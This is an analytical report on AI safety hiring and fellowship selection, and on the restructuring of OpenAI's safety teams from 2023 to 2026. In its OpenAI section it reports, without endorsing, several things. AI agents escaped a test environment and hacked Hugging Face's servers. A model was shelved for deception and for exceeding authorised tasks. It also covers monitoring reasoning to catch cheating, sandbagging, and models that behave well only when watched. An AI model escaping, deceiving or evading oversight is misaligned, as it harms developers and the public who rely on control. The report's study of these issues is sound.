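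Many staff never take a fellowship. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and learned that frontier developers fill many safety jobs from their existing engineering staff. These jobs involve turning research ideas into working products and require experience with large commercial systems. Security specialists probably also come mostly from ordinary jobs. Żurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies on one specialist job board required information-security skills, yet very few programmes train people for AI security. Government posts may require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, which narrows the pool of candidates.

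Figures on what fellows do later come mainly from the programmes themselves. MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It earlier reported 80 per cent for people who finished before 2025, with more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK institute and the think tank RAND. The two percentages cover different groups, so the lower one does not show that fellows have become less likely to stay. The percentages also do not show how many fellows would have found such jobs anyway, which is a real possibility given how competitive the places are.

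Data on fellows' earlier careers are poorer. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives applicants' degrees for five cohorts. The share with doctorates rose from 20 to 28 per cent over four cohorts and then apparently fell to 8 per cent in summer 2026. The fall may only reflect how MATS recorded degrees, because the categories for that summer add up to only 75 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent before. Degree level also does not show an applicant's field, such as security engineering or biology.

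### How mentors choose fellows

MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7 per cent), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). A language model first screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then scored the rest against written criteria. About 800 people reached the final stage, where they applied to "streams", each a mentor or research group with its own agenda. The streams tested or interviewed many of them and ranked 189, and the highest-ranked received offers.

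Most of the places were for technical research. The track for empirical research, which mainly involves experiments on AI models, had 1,683 applicants and 107 offers. The policy and strategy track had 445 applicants and 17 offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap.

MATS scored applicants in a way that favoured people who had already done similar research. For the empirical track, research skills made up 50 per cent of the total, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS then multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. A security engineer who scored 80 out of 100 on everything but had "distant" research experience would have their research score reduced to 48 and their total to 64. Someone with directly relevant experience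 would get the same total by scoring 64 on everything.

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* (2026) concludes that these multipliers are close to optimal, judged by how well the scores predicted which applicants the streams would rank. This shows that the formula matches mentors' preferences, which may differ from the ability to do good research. Across three earlier cohorts, MATS (2026) found that application data explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated their work.

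MATS also asked applicants to rank AI risks, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) compares these scores with the streams' choices, and MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) does the same for applicants' referees. The table combines the main results.

| Applicants, summer 2026 | Number | Share ranked by at least one stream |
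|---|---|---|
| All | 2,203 | 8.6% |
| Fifth whose order of risks was closest to the reference | 423 | 15.1% |
| Fifth whose order of risks was furthest from it | 449 | 3.8% |
| With a referee from an AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% |
| With a referee from government or a policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% |
| With a referee from university AI research | 772 | 11.3% |
| With a referee from the AI industry | 324 | 10.2% |
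| With a referee from another industry | 296 | 4.4% |

People whose order of risks was closest to the reference were four times as likely to be ranked as those whose order was furthest from it. This is more relevant to priorities than most research on ASA, which measured personality. But mentors may not have chosen people for their views. Someone who has done AI safety research will usually know which risks the field takes most seriously, and a newcomer could learn the expected order from a course. MATS thinks most of the effect came from the stages before mentors saw the applications. The scores still had some predictive value among the 791 finalists for empirical research. A randomly chosen ranked finalist would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for all applicants.

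The figures for referees are similarly ambiguous. A referee at an AI safety organisation may persuade a mentor, or may only show that the applicant has already done relevant work. Either way, an experienced engineer from a bank or a hospital, whose former managers have never worked on AI, starts at a disadvantage.

Mentors with different research agendas also look for different skills. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) reports that streams on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, favoured mathematics and research skills. Streams on oversight and control, which study how to supervise and restrict models that might misbehave, favoured software engineering and soft skills. The number of places each agenda receives therefore affects which professions the field recruits from.

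The choice of mentors determines those numbers. Filan's *MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which MATS picks advisers, the advisers assess mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants, and all had experience in AI safety work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. MATS generally accepted mentors who scored at least 7 out of 10. It also took some who scored between 5 and 7, partly to offset possible biases among the advisers.

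Established researchers choose the mentors, and the mentors choose people who can help with their projects, so existing research agendas can persist. But the same process lets a few people quickly change the mix of topics that fellows work on. MATS found that 52 per cent of fellows' presentations in its winter 2023–24 cohort featured interpretability. A year later, its advisers' ratings led MATS to accept a smaller share of the mentor applicants who worked on interpretability than of those who worked on evaluations or on oversight and control. MATS's autumn 2026 programme introduced tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations and fieldbuilding. A programme can bring in people from a new profession within months if it can find mentors from that profession.

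Once selected, fellows also absorb the field's outlook. One said in a MATS alumni survey that the programme had left them "much more 'in the alignment world'" and more likely to aim big life decisions towards AI safety.

### What employers look for

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 complained mainly of a shortage of senior researchers. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations with money to hire still turn away promising people. These organisations prefer recruits who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. A fellowship helps because a mentor has watched the candidate work for three months. Some employers thought this was still too short to tell whether a candidate could work independently or only did well under close supervision.

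Hiring through trusted colleagues probably makes organisations more alike, even when no one intends it. A manager who can't risk a bad hire will choose someone a friend has worked with over an equally able stranger, and the friend's contacts are mostly in the same field.

Technical organisations mostly wanted what MATS calls "Iterators", researchers who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a report on 31 earlier interviews, distinguished them from "Connectors", who develop new agendas, and "Amplifiers", who manage and support research. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the experimental work. If that happens, recruits will have more influence over priorities, because employers will hire them to choose the problems.

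MATS chose the organisations and describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, with fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. It also raises money to supply fellows to such employers, so it stands to benefit from the finding that fellowships are important for hiring.

BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found a similar demand for people who can lead work without much help. The hiring managers would accept a strong record from another field, such as engineering at a large technology company or policy work in government. But they wanted recruits to care about AI risk and to explain why the work mattered to them. BlueDot adds that employers see its course as a strong signal of motivation, a claim that also promotes the course.

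If employers screen for concern about AI risk, recruits from other professions will have views on it closer to those of existing staff than their former colleagues typically do. The screen is imprecise because "AI risk" can refer to cyberattacks as well as loss of control. A security engineer could sincerely express concern about AI risk in an interview and still consider misuse a higher priority than loss of control.

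### Researchers and generalists

Fellowships mostly train researchers, and some people in the field think other staff are now scarcer. Topaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* that organisations lack programme managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff and founders. They say able young people could learn these jobs but, with no recognised way to do so, take research fellowships for the credential and become researchers even when other work would suit them better. The post also announced a residency for generalists, so its writers had a programme to promote.

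Some evidence supports the imbalance. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* cites two analyses in which research vacancies attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attracted only a few. Żurek heard that many generalist jobs draw hundreds of applications, almost none of which meet the employer's expectations. Employers want experienced people who are committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people without that commitment.

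One reply is that organisations are short of experienced people rather than people for any particular role. The MATS interviews support this, since research groups were also short of senior people. Żurek thinks research managers are especially hard to find. They fall between the two categories because they need to understand research but don't have to be excellent researchers.

Another reply is that some of these jobs don't need a special route. Żurek points out that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field. Fieldbuilding is harder to staff from outside because it requires knowledge of the field's organisations, people and disputes, much of it unwritten. The argument for special training is therefore much stronger for people who will decide whom to train or fund than for accountants.

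The backgrounds of generalist staff affect an organisation's priorities because generalists often run its hiring rounds and fellowships. If nearly all of them are former researchers, they may judge candidates by whether they would make good researchers. An experienced administrator might be better at judging people from unfamiliar professions, but would have to rely on researchers to judge the technical work.

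### Professional background and views of risk

Few researchers have directly examined whether people from different professions in AI safety rank the risks differently, and the best available surveys have fewer than 100 participants.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI*. Of these, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI's interaction with society, 25 worked on governance and 10 on normative questions such as ethics. The respondents rated the seriousness and imminence of four scenarios, including the erosion of people's skills, biased decisions and human extinction.

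Researchers in different fields largely agreed about how serious the risks were, which is evidence against the idea that people's professions determine which risks they put first. The only clear difference was that governance researchers considered the scenarios more imminent than technical and sociotechnical researchers did. With about 30 people in each group, though, the survey could easily have missed moderate differences.

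How Bo and colleagues recruited participants may also have made the fields look more alike. Most participants came through a conference that brings AI safety and AI ethics researchers together, so they were probably more interested in each other's work than colleagues who didn't attend. Of the 93 participants, 77 identified with more than one research area.

Participants also rated scenarios that someone else had chosen. The managers in Beyer and colleagues' experiments noticed more problems when researchers encouraged them to, and listing four risks prompts people in a similar way. A technical researcher may agree that skill erosion is serious when asked about it, but not think of it when planning next year's work. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people will acknowledge than of how they would spend a limited budget.

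The fields differed more over methods. Bo and colleagues asked how useful it would be to study each scenario with human participants, for example by testing a remedy on users, and how useful other methods would be, such as an automated benchmark. Sociotechnical researchers preferred studies with people significantly more strongly than technical researchers did. Technical researchers also collaborated less with other disciplines. In 17 follow-up interviews, some participants thought their colleagues neglected studies of people because they did not know the methods or considered them less prestigious.

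A preference for certain methods could shift priorities even when everyone agrees about the risks. A team that is good at automated tests will find it easier to measure whether a model can write malicious code than whether months of conversation make users dependent on it. A team might also choose a project because it is cheaper, whatever its members' training. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of people that would have cost about $300,000.

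Staff also can't always work on what they think is important. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that their supervisor cared about improving benchmark scores, so the student planned to fit in the questions they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Counting that student's publications would reveal the supervisor's priorities more clearly than the student's own.

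O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on a scale of one to five. They invited 515 people and 53 took part. Some areas were rated by only three or four people, which limits what the results can show about each profession's priorities. The average importance rating was 4.50 for tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks (four raters), 4.67 for tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (three raters), and 4.75 for tests for deception and related behaviour (four raters).

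The survey by O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to rate only the areas they knew. A high score for cyberattack tests may mean that working in security makes people see the danger, or that people who already saw it chose that work. The survey can't show which. Researchers would have to ask people about AI risks before they chose a profession, or follow them as they moved from one to another. With three or four raters per area, the small differences between average scores also mean little. The survey left out research on AI's effects on society, and defined importance in terms of harms that kill more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion.

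Published research shows a much sharper division between AI safety and AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 from two AI ethics conferences. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, while the safety papers dealt more with risks from future capabilities. The study used a language model to classify the papers and found that 95.4 per cent did not engage in substance with the other field. The two fields did share some concerns, including transparency and weak governance.

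Some of that division follows from how the papers were selected. The ethics papers came from conferences that attract work on fairness, and most of the safety papers came from sources that specialise in safety. A researcher who works on both would be counted under whichever side published the paper. A narrow technical paper may have no reason to discuss another field's priorities. Bo and colleagues' survey and this comparison are compatible if researchers broadly agree on which risks are serious but write about the ones their own field rewards them for studying.

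Shared beliefs may matter more than shared professions. Bo and colleagues cite critics who think the field's origins made it too uniform, including Ahmed and colleagues, whose 2024 paper examines the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, roughly how a community decides what counts as knowledge. These critics point to the field's ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great weight in present decisions. A physicist and a lawyer who came to AI safety through the same movement may agree more about AI risks than two security engineers who did not. If so, counting professions would miss much of what changes when an organisation hires new people.

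### Dilution or correction

Some people fear that recruits from adjacent fields will dilute the field's concern about loss of control. A company hires security and product engineers for good reasons, and each of them does useful work, but the people most worried about loss of control gradually become a minority. Research on loss of control can then lose staff and computing time even if no one opposes it. The hypothetical team of 30 described earlier changed in this way.

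This worry leads some people to favour stricter screening. In its analysis, MATS mentions a memo in which Chris Ackerman argues for selecting more aggressively for commitment to AI safety. Żurek suggests that fellows without a strong commitment may be less likely to stay in the field, but adds that a fellowship has more scope to change what they do. The risk of growth also seems to depend on how soon powerful AI arrives. MATS once argued that careful, slower research would make sense if powerful AI were a long way off, and that MATS's own work mattered more if powerful AI were close.

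Others see recruitment from adjacent fields as a way to correct the narrow views of a small founding group. For example, employers in the MATS interviews said that many technically strong candidates did not understand how government institutions work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that when safety and ethics researchers work separately, problems that concern both can go unstudied. March's simulation also supports this view, because recruits with different beliefs could keep an organisation learning. A fellowship that admits people partly because they already agree gives up some of that benefit.

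The two sides disagree partly about whether the founders' ranking of risks is right. Surveys can't settle this, because they measure what experts believe, and the experts mostly come from the groups whose judgement is in dispute.

A score for agreement with a reference order also gives the same low mark to someone who has never thought about AI risks and to someone who has spent 20 years investigating fraud and has good reasons to put AI-enabled crime first. Rejecting the first person reduces dilution with little loss, but the second is the kind of recruit who might correct the field. Interviewers could tell them apart by asking for their reasons, though this would take far more time than scoring 2,200 forms.

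Narrowness and dilution are probably concerns for different kinds of employer. Small research organisations that hire former fellows on trusted recommendations are more at risk of narrowness than dilution, because their recruits have passed several filters for agreement. Dilution is more likely at frontier developers that move engineers from product teams into safety work, since these engineers bypass most of those filters. This is especially so when the company is growing quickly and the transferred engineers soon help to choose the next recruits.

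## Safety teams at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's official goal throughout has been to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Between 2024 and 2026 it closed, merged or divided five safety groups, and nearly everyone who had led them left the company or moved to other work. Many commentators see a steady decline in its commitment to safety, a view that the dates of these changes support better for 2024 than for 2026.

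### The teams and their leaders

The table lists the groups in the order in which they ended.

| Team | Dates | Main concern | Leaders, and where they came from | Who took over the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Loss of control | Ilya Sutskever (co-founder and chief scientist) and Jan Leike (DeepMind) | John Schulman, a co-founder, until August 2024; later Mia Glaese, as head of alignment |
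| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Whether the company and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage (policy research at Oxford) | Several teams, including Mission Alignment |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | Joshua Achiam (an OpenAI safety researcher) | Other teams, which took its seven staff |
| Safety Systems | Under research from July 2026 | Tests and safeguards for new models | Lilian Weng, then Johannes Heidecke (both from inside OpenAI) | Glaese, with Saachi Jain as interim head |
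| Preparedness | Late 2023 to July 2026, though OpenAI denies closing it | Mainly misuse | Aleksander Mądry (MIT), Joaquin Quiñonero Candela (formerly of Facebook), Dylan Scandinaro (Anthropic) | Separate leads for each risk, under Jain |

OpenAI gave Superalignment four years to find a way of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. According to Lawfare, it also publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after his co-leader Sutskever, and wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) quotes Leike as having disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about core priorities "for quite some time". By that account, the work lost priority before the team's leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team afterwards. Sutskever had probably lost influence some months earlier, when he and other board members dismissed the chief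 executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and Altman returned within days.

Within weeks of closing the team, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee (Fortune, *OpenAI announces new safety board*, 2024). Its first members included Altman, other directors and five technical leaders. By April 2025, only two of those five still had the same or similar roles at the company, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

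The AGI Readiness team's work was closer to policy research than to engineering. Brundage left in October 2024, saying that it had become hard to publish on everything he thought important, and the team closed. Its economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist.

Mission Alignment was a team of seven whose job, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, was to promote the company's stated mission. Gizmodo treats it as the apparent successor to Superalignment, which seems too generous for such a small team with such a broad brief. Its closure is weak evidence about research on loss of control. Achiam became "chief futurist" and then left the company in July 2026.

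Heidecke left OpenAI that month as the company reorganised its safety teams. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that he had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since 2024. The safety teams now report to Glaese, who worked at DeepMind before heading alignment research at OpenAI. She is now vice-president of research and safety and reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. According to Stan, this is the second time in under two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research lead.

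Accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has its Preparedness team. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the team still exists, with research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. Both sides describe much the same arrangement but disagree about whether three leads who report to the head of safety are still a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

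A change in leaders' professional backgrounds is a poor explanation for changes in OpenAI's safety work. Brundage came from policy research, but most of the other leaders were machine-learning researchers, and so were most of their replacements. Security engineers and biologists may have become more common in less senior roles.

### Counts of departures

The best-known count of OpenAI's AGI safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024. He estimated that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at the company and that about 16 remained by August (Fortune, 2024). AGI safety here means work on stopping future systems from causing a catastrophe, so the estimate excludes staff who dealt with problems such as offensive answers in ChatGPT.

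This is one person's estimate, and Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI, so he must have relied partly on former colleagues for the second number. Public reports broadly support it. Fortune's article names ten people who left between May and August. Adding Kokotajlo and two researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that April makes 13, compared with the 14 that the estimate implies, although some of the 13 may not have been among his 30.

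Two months later, Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. That phrase covers many more people than Kokotajlo had counted. If the figure came from his estimate, as seems likely, the Fortune article overstated how many people had left.

Later counts of departures cover different groups of staff. Heidecke was the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years, depending on who qualifies, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Business Insider counted 12 departures in 2026, but included executives of every kind. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names four people from safety and ethics who had left by mid-August: Heidecke; Achiam; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year.

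None of these counts includes recruits. In the worked example of a growing safety team, recruits changed the balance of opinion more than resignations did. Even if all the counts are right, OpenAI could employ more safety researchers in 2026 than in 2023, with a different view of the risks.

The 2024 departures look like attrition as described in attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) theory, in which people who don't fit an organisation leave. But the theory predicts that founders' priorities will survive. At OpenAI, the people who no longer fitted were a co-founder and several senior researchers, so attrition removed an early priority.

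### Changes in the work

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. For each risk it tracks, it sets capability levels at which the company must have safeguards in place. The first version appeared in December 2023 and the second in April 2025.

| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
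| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Under study |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |
| Model autonomy | Tracked | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards under study |

The second version kept both of the main misuse risks but dropped persuasion, the closest thing to a societal harm in the first. The change in priority for loss of control is harder to judge, because the second version names more ways it could happen, but only self-improvement has thresholds that can delay a release.

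Staff changes came before this revision. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that in July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry, who set up the Preparedness team, to another research job. About half of the AGI safety staff had left by that August. Candela, Mądry's successor, stepped down around the time the second version appeared. This timing is consistent with new staff bringing new priorities, but the framework also gives another reason. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm is either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Propaganda that gradually changes public opinion is unlikely to meet those conditions, whoever applies them. However, a team of social scientists might have chosen different conditions.

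OpenAI also tests for risks that the framework does not cover. In October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests. By then, families had begun to sue the company over the suicides of users. Lawsuits and press coverage are enough to explain the new tests without assuming that staff changes played a part.

In one case the work clearly changed before the team's structure did. In July 2026, three research leads took over from the Preparedness team, one for each category that the Preparedness Framework had tracked since April 2025. Scandinaro, who had run the whole team for about five months, now works on self-improving AI.

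At least part of Superalignment's research agenda moved with the people who had worked on it. In December 2023 the team published a paper on "weak-to-strong generalisation", which tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as people would have to supervise machines cleverer than themselves. Seven of the paper's 12 authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024. Leike joined Anthropic and listed weak-to-strong generalisation among his new team's topics, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024).

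OpenAI's remaining researchers continued to work on loss of control. Bowen Baker, one of the five authors who had stayed, led a paper in March 2025 on monitoring the reasoning that models write before they answer, in order to catch them cheating. The departures may have made room for this subject, but researchers also had something new to monitor, because in September 2024 OpenAI had released its first model that reasoned at length before answering.

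In July 2025, Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of the testing organisation Apollo Research led a paper urging developers to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI later hired both, but its own researchers had been publishing on the subject before they came. Someone who compared only the staff lists and publications for 2026 might have wrongly concluded that the two brought this priority with them.

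Job advertisements are weaker evidence, because they show what managers wanted when they wrote them, and at OpenAI that could change within months. When Altman advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, he mentioned models' effect on mental health and their growing ability to find flaws in software. Scandinaro got the job in February, and by August the post no longer existed in that form.

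### The dismissals and resignation of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's summary of the report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed breaches of its policies and of the trust its work requires (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

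Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the four-page letter that Korbak, Balesni and Wang published on 8 October, and their separate explanations. They denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak said the company had told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." The stated reason for Wang's firing was that she had read an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it.

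OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no details of the breaches. According to the article, the letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

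In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked in safety, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said OpenAI had told him that he was fired rather than warned because of a memo he wrote about the company's security. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi found no denial of this claim.

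Outsiders cannot settle either dispute, because a researcher can break a company's rules while doing useful safety work. Achiam, by then a former employee, reasonably argued about the 2026 case that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that it matters a great deal what kind of information OpenAI accused these three of mishandling. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes his comment.

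Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI lost two specialists in monitoring models' reasoning. The letter says that current employees had become afraid to speak up, although its writers are not neutral witnesses to how their former colleagues feel. If that is right, the dismissals could affect priorities more through the people who stayed than through the three who left, because staff who disagree may keep quiet and the team may look united when it isn't.

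Two days after the first reports, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' account in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He objected less to OpenAI's rules than to its culture of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when something goes wrong. He thought the failures would grow as the models became more powerful.

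According to the translation in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing a nuclear meltdown or financial collapse. He also described a training run in which the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model. Someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. A nuclear engineer would expect a dangerous reading to shut a reactor down automatically, and might have asked beforehand why the training system didn't do the same.

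Robinson based his description on the people he had met, not on a staff survey. He also accepts that new science is needed to tell whether a model behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched, which a safety engineer from an airline would not know how to do. Still, the example shows how a missing profession could affect safety work without changing which risks the company puts first. Everyone at OpenAI may have agreed that a runaway model was dangerous and still built an alarm that depended on a person noticing it.

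OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Some online commentators suggested that people who resign on principle should disclose how much money they made before leaving.

### Two delayed models

OpenAI could point to two recent examples of slowing or shelving a model over safety concerns. In early August 2026 it slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached what it called a critical threshold, The Next Web reports. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Reuters reported that Jain had found it below the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping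 to authorised tasks.

These decisions are strong evidence against a simple decline, if the measure is which test results can block a release. The September decision matters more because it stopped a launch over deception and exceeding instructions. Both are loss-of-control problems, the kind of risk that Superalignment had worked on before it closed two years earlier. OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases in general.

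The delay was not long, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A failed alignment test also means that the company had trained a model it could not yet make behave well enough. Shelving the model is evidence that the tests affected OpenAI's release decisions, but not that the company had put enough people or computing power into alignment research beforehand.

The new caution more likely came from political, financial and legal pressure than from staffing. The Hugging Face break-in had drawn attention from regulators and members of Congress only weeks earlier, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they also required its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain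 (2026), a campaign that follows the agreements closely, considers this the most important of 20 concessions.

Paul Christiano's appointment may also have mattered. On 9 September Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of its foundation and the Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on safety decisions. He wrote at the time that there was a serious risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. OpenAI shelved the model less than three weeks later, though there is no public evidence that he influenced the decision. Counts of departures from the safety teams leave out his arrival, even though he had more authority over releases than most of the people who had left.

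### Separate teams or embedded staff

In a memo to staff that WIRED saw, Chen attributed the July merger to the growing demands on safety as OpenAI trained models at "a much faster cadence" and released them at shorter intervals. That pace is a good reason to put safety researchers among the people who train the models. They might be able to fix a problem during training, whereas a separate team that receives a finished model two weeks before launch can do little except ask for a delay.

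The Next Web criticises the reorganisation but gives another argument for it. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and its members may not know the models well. Many security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams for that reason. Superalignment's history is also some evidence against keeping safety teams separate. The team had prominent leaders and a public promise of computing power, but by Leike's account it still struggled to get chips.

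One argument against embedding is that it can keep safety objections from reaching an organisation's leaders. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so if the two compete for computing time, she can decide between them before Altman or the board learns that there was a disagreement. Because the Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau was separate, commissioners could hear its objections directly, although the bureau had little effect until they chose to listen.

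Embedded safety researchers who spend every day with people trying to launch a model may also absorb some of their enthusiasm for launching it, much as recruits absorb their colleagues' culture in Harrison and Carroll's simulation. Safety researchers can influence their colleagues in the same way if they are numerous or senior enough, and OpenAI did put a head of alignment in charge of the merged organisation. The company has not published figures that would show which group is larger in the merged teams.

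Dividing the work by subject creates a further problem. The Next Web's main criticism is that "no single team now holds the whole picture". The Hugging Face break-in required skill at hacking, but it happened because agents did something their developers had not intended. A cybersecurity lead would naturally study the hacking, and an alignment researcher the unintended behaviour. Jain's job includes putting the two together, which may work well as long as whoever holds the post has the time and standing to do it.

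Much of the disagreement comes from treating two safety jobs as one. The case for embedding is strongest for making a model safer, which requires daily contact with the people training it. It is weaker for deciding whether the model is safe enough to release, because the people who trained it have a reason to want it released. OpenAI now does the safety improvement work inside research and leaves the final say on release to a board committee. Both delays came after the merger, so embedding has not prevented the company from stopping a model, at least in the months after a public embarrassment.

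However, most of the committee's information comes from staff who report to the head of research. Outside testers such as METR are another source. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI might use their case to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access, which would leave the directors more dependent on the company's own account of its models.

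## Anthropic: founders from OpenAI, then rapid growth

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it later hired some of the safety researchers who left OpenAI. According to Contrary Research, Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. Colleagues who left with them included Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Benjamin Mann. Dario Amodei became chief executive, and the founders said they wanted to put safety first.

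Anthropic's official goal is close to OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, states the goal as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Any effect of the founders' departure from OpenAI would therefore have to appear in operative goals.

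### Leavers as founders

ASA theory mostly concerns how departures change the organisation people leave, but Anthropic's history makes it possible to follow the leavers too. If the theory is right, people who fitted OpenAI badly left it, those who stayed were more alike, and the leavers then attracted and chose people like themselves at Anthropic. The two companies should therefore have become less similar, and people who shared the founders' outlook should later have moved mainly from OpenAI to Anthropic.

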